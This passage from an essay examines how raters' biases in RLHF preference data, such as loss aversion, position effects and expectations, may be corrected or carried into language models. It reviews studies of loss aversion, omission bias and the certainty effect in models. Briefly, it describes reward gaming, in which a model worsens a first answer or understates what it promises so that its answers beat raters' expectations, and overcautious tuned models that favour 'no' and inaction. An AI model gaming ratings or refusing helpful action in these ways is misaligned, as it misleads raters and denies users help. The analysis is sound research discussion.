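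Infante and colleagues argue that "purifying" such preferences presupposes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They imagine Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends on what is displayed most prominently, and a "SuperReasoner" who is just like Joe but has perfect memory, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner could use these abilities to find the cheapest electricity tariff, because every supplier's electricity is the same and paying less is better. But his choice between cream cake and fruit might still depend on how they are displayed, because neither is the correct answer.

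The objection also applies to inferring an answer's quality from a disappointed rater's verdict. The inference works only because the formula assumes that raters with different expectations perceive the same underlying quality.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers one of two replies in defense of purification. It distinguishes procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together), and argues that structural rationality can make sense of purification without an inner agent. But coherence alone would not determine a price for the mug, since the student would be coherent if she stuck to either $7.12 or $3.12.

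The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds a more modest view, that preferences are evidence of well-being and distorted preferences are poor evidence. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize. His view suggests that developers should check raters' judgments against results, such as whether the user's code ran, although this works much better for code than for poems.

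### Trusting only choices that hold across frames

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge welfare from people's choices without a theory of why they make them. They divide each decision into the options and the *ancillary conditions*, which may affect the choice but which a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples include an anchor, the way the options are presented, and a label marking one as the status quo. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, under any ancillary conditions. Where her choices conflict, the planner has "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

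They prove that no rule can settle more cases without sometimes overruling a choice. They also prove that the resulting ranking has no cycles if the planner knows what people choose from larger sets as well as from pairs. Preference data often contain only pairs, so a developer who applied the rule to such data would lose this guarantee.

In the earlier example with λ = 2.25, the rater's expectations decided whether she preferred answer A (9 for helpfulness, 5 for safety) or answer B (7 and 6). She would prefer either one to answer C (7 and 5) whatever she expected. The rule therefore ranks A and B above C but does not rank them against each other.

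Cases like A and B may be common. Expectations can reverse such a choice only if λ exceeds the ratio of the larger lead to the smaller. If the two answers' leads are independent and equally likely to take any size up to the same maximum, the rule leaves a fraction 1 − 1/λ of such pairs undecided, which is 56% at λ = 2.25, 49% at 1.955 and 24% at 1.31.

Random error makes the problem worse because the rule allows no exceptions. A rater who picks the better answer 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of picking it ten times out of ten. In practice, a developer would have to replace "never" with something like "wins a clear majority under every condition".

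Infante and colleagues call the basic rule "rather unhelpful" because it ranks only the pairs on which choices agree. To reduce the number of conflicts, Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to discard choices that a person made while misperceiving her options. They also prove that the ambiguity shrinks as people's choices become more consistent. Position effects are small on average, so they should cause little ambiguity, but expectations could cause more if λ is near 2.

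A planner may be able to leave a question open, but a language model has to write something. If the developer drops the undecided pairs, the output will depend on the starting model and what it learns from the other pairs.

### Why the developer asked the raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers' reasons for collecting verdicts determine when they may overrule a rater. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under *evidence*, raters supply independent information about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Under *authority*, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system behaves. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to reference dependence.

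| Role of the raters | When designers may overrule them | Treatment of reference dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whenever the designers disagree | Replace the rater's expectations with the designers' standard |
| Evidence about facts | When they have better evidence | Remove it as a measurement error |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | When the verdict misrepresents the community | Remove effects of the rating task, but keep loss aversion that the community shares |
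| Authority | Not merely because they think the verdict is wrong | Design a fair procedure beforehand, then respect the result |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. On that view, a contractor's disappointment matters only if the researchers would have shared it. He classifies Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants as evidence, because the company mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

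Mixing these roles can defeat the purpose of asking raters. Coyne considers the authority and extension roles incompatible, since raters have no independent authority if they lose their place or their vote for disagreeing with the designers. Horter and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to verdicts that a language model classifies as biased, fits the evidence role but would undermine the authority of a representative panel. Coyne also warns that a company could claim to defer to the public while keeping control, and so appear to be no longer responsible for harm.

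He recommends different procedures for different qualities. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence about facts, and judging whether a song lyric is offensive requires evidence about community standards. The designers can mainly decide a model's tone, while its stance on a political controversy requires authority. If he is right, a developer should not apply one correction for loss aversion, or one value of λ, to all her data.

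### Three cases

Nobody has a good reason to preserve a position effect. Users usually see one answer, so left and right don't matter to them, and few raters would defend choosing an answer because it was on the left. If two answers are almost equally good, there may be no preference to recover, but correcting for position then rightly produces a near tie. The developer can measure the effect without deciding what raters ought to value, and can randomise positions before anyone votes while still treating the raters as an authority.

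A *harsh score after a good previous answer* is harder to handle, and the right treatment depends on who gave the score. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish conditions of choice from conditions of experience by asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses the car, so it is part of the option. A paid rater's queue isn't part of the option, because the user who receives the answer won't have read the items before it. The developer should therefore remove the queue's influence on the score.

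In a conversation, however, the user has read the previous answer, and her disappointment is part of her experience. The case for modelling is better here, but modelling can reward a model for making its first answer worse. Suppose a user expects a 6 at first and then judges each answer against the one before. Answers of 8 and 6 have a total quality of 14, with a felt gain of 2 and, at λ = 2.25, a felt loss of 4.5. At w = 1 the total is 11.5. Two answers of quality 6 involve no gain or loss and total 12. The second pair scores higher only if λ is above 2, and at λ = 2.25 only if w is above 0.8. A developer could avoid this problem by using the harsh score to learn that users dislike a drop in quality, while still rewarding each answer for its own quality.

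A heavier penalty for harmful advice can be justified without appealing to psychology, because a wrong dose can do far more damage than a right one does good. A developer who corrected every asymmetry in raters' verdicts would therefore discard accurate information about consequences. KTO's weight for undesirable answers is an imprecise way to apply this penalty. Unless the developer sets weights for individual examples, raising it increases the penalty for a clumsy sentence as much as for a dangerous dose.

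The developer could also count the same harm twice. Suppose some advice has a 95% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 5% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the model should give it. If the developer multiplies the harm by a loss-aversion factor of 2.25, the total becomes −0.175 and the model should refuse. The 10 units already reflect how bad the harm is, so the extra factor is justified only if people still want added protection against losses after seeing the full consequences.

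Wording can change the answer to that last question. A refusal looks safe if the reference point is having no advice, but it looks like a loss if the reference point is getting help. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would support the extra penalty only if people chose it under both descriptions. If they didn't, someone would still have to set the weight. Coyne leaves open how to weigh one quality against another, but he treats it as the same kind of question, which designers may decide themselves, seek evidence about, or let a representative group decide.

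### The charge of paternalism

A developer who corrects people's verdicts may be replacing their judgement with her own. Infante and colleagues argue that the word "mistake" makes this easier to accept. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate openly overrides a real wish, whereas a planner who calls a wish mistaken can present herself as helping people get what they want. Coyne raises a related worry that the extension role gives a few designers power over a system that many people use.

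One reply is that influence is unavoidable. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who developed the cafeteria example, point out that the cafeteria's director has to put some food at the front. A developer also has to choose an order, a wording and a loss function, and even DPO's standard loss gives shortfalls more weight than equal gains. Leaving the data alone is therefore not neutral, but this doesn't justify any particular correction, and some choices, such as random order, favour nobody.

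Bernheim and Rangel's idea of a mistake gives a more limited defence of correction. They locate the mistake in how a person understands her options, not in what she chooses given that understanding. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Stopping her does not override anything she wants. By this standard, a developer may discount a rater's verdict if there is evidence, such as reading times, that the rater skipped the second answer, but not if the rater read both answers and strongly dislikes being let down. Bernheim and Rangel allow more intervention for young children and people with dementia, whose choices may give little reliable guidance.

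The charge of paternalism also has less force for paid raters than for users, because a contractor who judges answers on a stranger's behalf is giving an opinion about someone else's interests, while a user who presses thumbs down is reporting her own experience. Instead of reinterpreting her click, the developer could offer her a setting that favours dependable answers over ambitious ones. But Bernheim and Rangel caution that a choice between ways of choosing has no special authority over other choices. The user's choice of setting could depend on wording or defaults, just as her clicks do.

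## What do models absorb if nothing is done?

A developer who doesn't correct raters' judgments trains the model on any biases in them. Some of these biases cancel out over many judgments, but others reach the finished model and can grow stronger during training. Language models show several human-like biases, including a strong preference for inaction in some moral choices, but most models show little loss aversion. The biases they do show may not have come from raters, because models also learn from ordinary text and written demonstrations.

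### From a verdict to a habit

A reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so a rater's bias can teach it to favour one kind of answer only if the bias correlates with something in that text. If the developer randomises the positions of the answers and the order of each rater's queue, position effects and contrast with the previous item add noise but average out.

Biases towards caution, a confident tone or familiar phrasing persist because these features are part of the answer, and training can strengthen these biases. In the earlier example of raters under strain, a 53% to 47% preference for supportive answers multiplied the odds of such answers by about 3.3 in the optimal model. A model that wrote them half the time before training would then write them 77% of the time. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but a slight preference among raters can become a strong one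 in the model. A model that is more biased than people could therefore have learned the bias from them. Lenient raters could make a model more permissive about harm in the same way.

In a simulation by Horter and colleagues, a model trained on mostly biased labels almost stopped giving correct answers. This confirms that biased labels can have this effect, but it doesn't show how much bias real raters pass on.

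Loss aversion would take a less obvious form. In an earlier example with λ = 2.25, a rater who expected 6 for both helpfulness and safety preferred an answer that scored 7 and 6 to one that scored 9 and 5, even though the second had the higher total. A model trained on many such verdicts would learn to avoid weak points, even when that made its answers somewhat worse overall. It would not necessarily learn to refuse a bet on a coin toss, because the verdicts don't involve bets. Yet researchers usually test models for loss aversion with gambles, so they may be measuring a trait that models wouldn't learn from preference data even if every rater were loss averse.

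### Loss aversion in models

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* estimated λ for nine chat models from choices between a gamble and a sure amount, with sums from £0.20 to £12. Seven of the nine estimates were between 1.03 and 1.19. The other two came from models whose choices made less sense. GPT-4o mini, with a λ of 0.88, took the gamble more than half the time even when it was worth less on average than the sure amount. Llama 4 Maverick, with a λ of 1.59, rarely gambled whatever the odds, and its overall rate of gambling predicted its choices better than any version of prospect theory did.

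In the other models, λ is only slightly above 1, and even that may not be loss aversion. Five of them nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, and when the expected values were equal, they usually took the sure option. A model that always followed this pattern would refuse an even chance of winning or losing £5 but accept an even chance of winning £6 or losing £5. If value is linear, any λ between 1 and 1.2 fits both choices.

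In the same study, the models rated how each outcome would feel on a scale from −50 to +50. When each outcome came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains further from zero than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale but large losses about halfway from zero to the bottom. In a similar experiment, people rated gains and losses about equally far from zero.

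The format changed the result, as it can with human raters. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became nearly proportional to the sums of money. One model no longer weighted gains more than losses, and the other now weighted losses slightly more.

A model can show this pattern without any human verdicts. The version of Llama 3.1 405B trained only to predict text rated a £5 gain at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32. The study suggests that the cause may be that positive words are more common than negative ones in ordinary language. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model and an earlier wording of the prompts, and the researchers had no chat version of the model to compare it with.

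Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They offered it coin tosses with different gains G and losses L, and estimated the line along which it accepted half of them. For a loss-averse chooser with linear value, that line is

$$G = \lambda L$$

Tak and colleagues found little evidence of loss aversion in the model, with λ near 1. But it had other biases. It strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown chance, and its buying prices were higher than its selling prices, which is the reverse of the endowment effect. When prompted to act afraid, the model refused every gamble, so they could no longer estimate λ from its choices.

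### Does prospect theory describe models?

Two papers reach apparently opposite conclusions. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, reports that prospect theory "emerges" in language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, conclude that the theory does not reliably describe the models.

Payne gave models short stories about sport, business, careers and international crises. Each story offered a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same expected value. Each had two versions, one describing the outcomes as gains and the other as losses. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss version. The table combines the results for GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning.

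| Story | Took a risk, loss version | Took a risk, gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 92% | 11% |
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

The first three stories fit the prediction, the merger story shows almost no effect, and the career story shows the opposite effect. When Payne gave two of the models similar choices in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared. He concludes that models absorb attitudes to risk from the language people use about particular situations.

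The championship story exaggerates the effect of framing. In the gain version the game is tied, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who cared only about winning would also take more risks when far behind, so the two versions differ in more than wording.

Payne's design also can't measure λ, because all the options in a version lie on the same side of the reference point. Suppose a team could lose 2 more points. The safe option limits the loss to 1.5 points, and the riskiest option is a gamble with a 25% chance of preventing the loss. With α = 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the safe option is worth −1.43λ and the gamble −1.38λ, so the gamble has the higher value at any positive λ. When the same options are framed as gains, the safe option is a sure 0.5 points, worth 0.54, and the gamble is a 25% chance of 2 points, worth 0.46, so the safe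 option has the higher value. The curvature of the value function alone produces this switch.

Wang and colleagues instead gave seven models a series of numerical lotteries that economists use to estimate λ in people. For two of the models, prospect theory predicted the choices too poorly for the estimates to be informative. Among the other five, λ ranged from 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B to 4.00 for GPT-5 Mini. These extremes may simply be the limits of the fitting procedure. The researchers also told GPT-5 Mini and the one other model capable of extended reasoning not to calculate expected values. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5 Mini, had a λ of 1.03 in the psychophysics study. The difference between the two results may reflect the instructions more than the models.

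Wang and colleagues also measured what probability each model assigned to phrases such as "highly likely". When they replaced the numerical probabilities with these phrases, the estimates changed again.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Payne tested whether a story about losses leads to riskier choices than a story about gains, while Wang and colleagues tested whether one value function can predict a model's choices between lotteries. A model could reproduce the way people talk about a desperate football team without having a stable λ. Payne's mathematical test, which resembles Wang and colleagues' task, supports this reading.

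### Inaction and the answer "no"

Models and people differ more clearly in moral dilemmas. *Omission bias* is a preference for harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. Loss aversion could produce it if doing nothing is the reference point, because the harms of acting would then weigh more than its benefits. But people may also feel less responsible for what they fail to prevent, so omission bias alone is not evidence of loss aversion.

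Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested for this bias in four studies (*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, 2025). In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good (design described in Dolan, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, 2025). In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

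The models also tended to answer "no". To tell this tendency apart from omission bias, a researcher has to ask both whether to act and whether to refrain. Suppose a model says yes to "Should I act?" 30% of the time and yes to "Should I refrain?" 50% of the time, so that it recommends acting in 50% of its answers to the second question. The 20-point gap between the two questions comes from the wording, while the average of 40% suggests a mild preference for inaction. With only the first question, that preference would look twice as large, because 30% is 20 points below an even split and 40% is 10 points below.

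The second study used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas with 474 new participants, and the third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Both biases persisted in the models, and 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives their size.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant acting | About half | About half |
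| Chose the altruistic option when it meant doing nothing | About half | 99.25% |
| Gap between "yes" and "no" wordings | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

The first two rows concern questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that the person hates but that benefits many people. The models were more altruistic than people only when altruism required no action.

Small details of a prompt can distort such measurements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Cheung and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem than results from a single set of questions would be, because the biases appeared with several kinds of dilemma and prompt.

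Their last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's result shows that not all fine-tuning produces these biases.

This is good evidence that chatbot tuning brought out the biases in Llama, but it doesn't show that raters were responsible. Chatbot tuning usually combines written demonstrations with preference training, and the developer's own rules influence both. If raters resemble the participants, who hardly showed the yes–no bias, they can't have passed it on simply by sharing it. They might have approved of answers that said no, perhaps because "no" sounds prudent when someone asks whether to do something drastic. None of the four studies asked people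 to rate the models' answers, so this is a guess. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings are not enough to detect or prevent such biases, which is a weaker claim than that the ratings cause them.

### Before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, came closer to isolating preference training by measuring three biases in models before and after tuning. Two changed markedly, the *certainty effect* and *belief bias*. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure thing. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

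The bias score is the share of answers that match the bias in a version of the question framed to elicit it, minus the share in a neutral version.

| Bias | GPT-3 | After instruction tuning | After instruction tuning and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Most of the belief bias appeared with instruction tuning, before RLHF. The certainty effect rose most with RLHF, which makes it the best candidate here for a bias that preference training strengthened. These gambles involve no losses, so the effect isn't loss aversion. It is also hard to see how raters who compared ordinary answers would have taught it directly. They may have rewarded a generally cautious tone that carried over to gambles, but the experiment didn't test that.

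The models in the last two columns were commercial releases, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and other changes in their training could have contributed. The third bias was the *decoy effect*, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. None of the three models showed a strong human-like pattern for this bias.

A low score before tuning is also ambiguous, because a model that ignores the question and picks at random scores zero, just like a perfectly consistent one. Tuning may therefore reveal a bias by making the model respond to the question. Itzhak and colleagues also measured the two kinds of model differently. They read the tuned models' written answers, but for the untuned models they compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. The untuned Llama in Cheung and colleagues' study may also have picked answers at random.

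Biases can also grow without RLHF. Google's T5 scored −0.03 for belief bias on valid arguments, while Flan-T5, a version tuned on instructions and answers, scored 0.50. A developer who saw a similar increase in a chatbot might wrongly attribute it to the raters.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that pretraining is the main source of models' biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two datasets of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the tuning data is the main source, while versions of the same original model should have similar biases if pretraining is.

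Thirty of the biases came from a benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark has 30,000 tests, including some for loss aversion, framing and a preference for the status quo.

Models that shared pretraining were more alike than models that shared tuning data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining, 0.028 for models grouped by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. The certainty effect, for example, had moved in opposite directions in the original tuned models, to −0.13 in OLMo and 0.17 in T5. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones.

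Pretraining clearly mattered more than the choice between these two datasets, but the groups overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.104. The two original models also differ in design and size, so their pretraining text may not explain the whole difference. The same pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

This experiment doesn't contradict the 2023 results, since tuning could strengthen biases in general while pretraining determines which ones a model is prone to. More importantly for raters, the main experiment varied only instruction data. It shows that demonstrations have limited power to change a model's pattern of biases, but it didn't directly test preference pairs. Even demonstrations can indirectly pass on the effects of raters' judgments. ShareGPT, a dataset used in the Llama 2 and Mistral comparison, consists of conversations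 with ChatGPT, so a model that imitates them may pick up habits from ChatGPT's own preference training.

### Which values come from raters?

A trait that people and models share may come from pretraining text, written demonstrations or preference data. To show that preference training caused it, researchers have to measure the same model just before and just after that stage. They may also need more than one training run, because in the 2025 experiment some biases were near zero with one random seed and much larger with another. Even a reliable change would show only that the stage mattered. The cause could be the developer's instructions to raters or the training method, rather than a bias in the raters.

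By this standard, none of these studies shows that a model absorbed a particular value from raters' biases. They do show that chatbot tuning can bring out a preference for inaction, at least in Llama 3.1, and that the certainty effect was much stronger in a GPT-3 model with RLHF than in one with instruction tuning alone. Most of the λ values measured in models are close to 1, so there is little loss aversion to explain. The average in Brown and colleagues' collection of human estimates is much higher, at 1.955. Either raters' loss aversion doesn't carry over to models, or it affects how they write answers, which tests with gambles would miss.

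Models could plausibly learn a preference for the status quo from raters. Advice to leave things as they are rarely looks reckless, and a rater who sees only the text never learns whether inaction did harm. The models in Cheung and colleagues' study did tend to recommend keeping existing policies, even when a controversial change would benefit public health. But cautious demonstrations or a developer's rules about avoiding harm could have the same effect.

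The case for *beating low expectations* is weaker. If raters reward answers that exceed what they expected, a model could learn to open with a modest promise and then do better. The incentive is strongest when raters give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, because in a comparison they also judge the answer against its rival. No study described here has looked for this habit, and one earlier result suggests the opposite. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found more errors in cautiously worded answers than in authoritative ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer in the cautious ones. Ratings like these would teach a model to sound confident.
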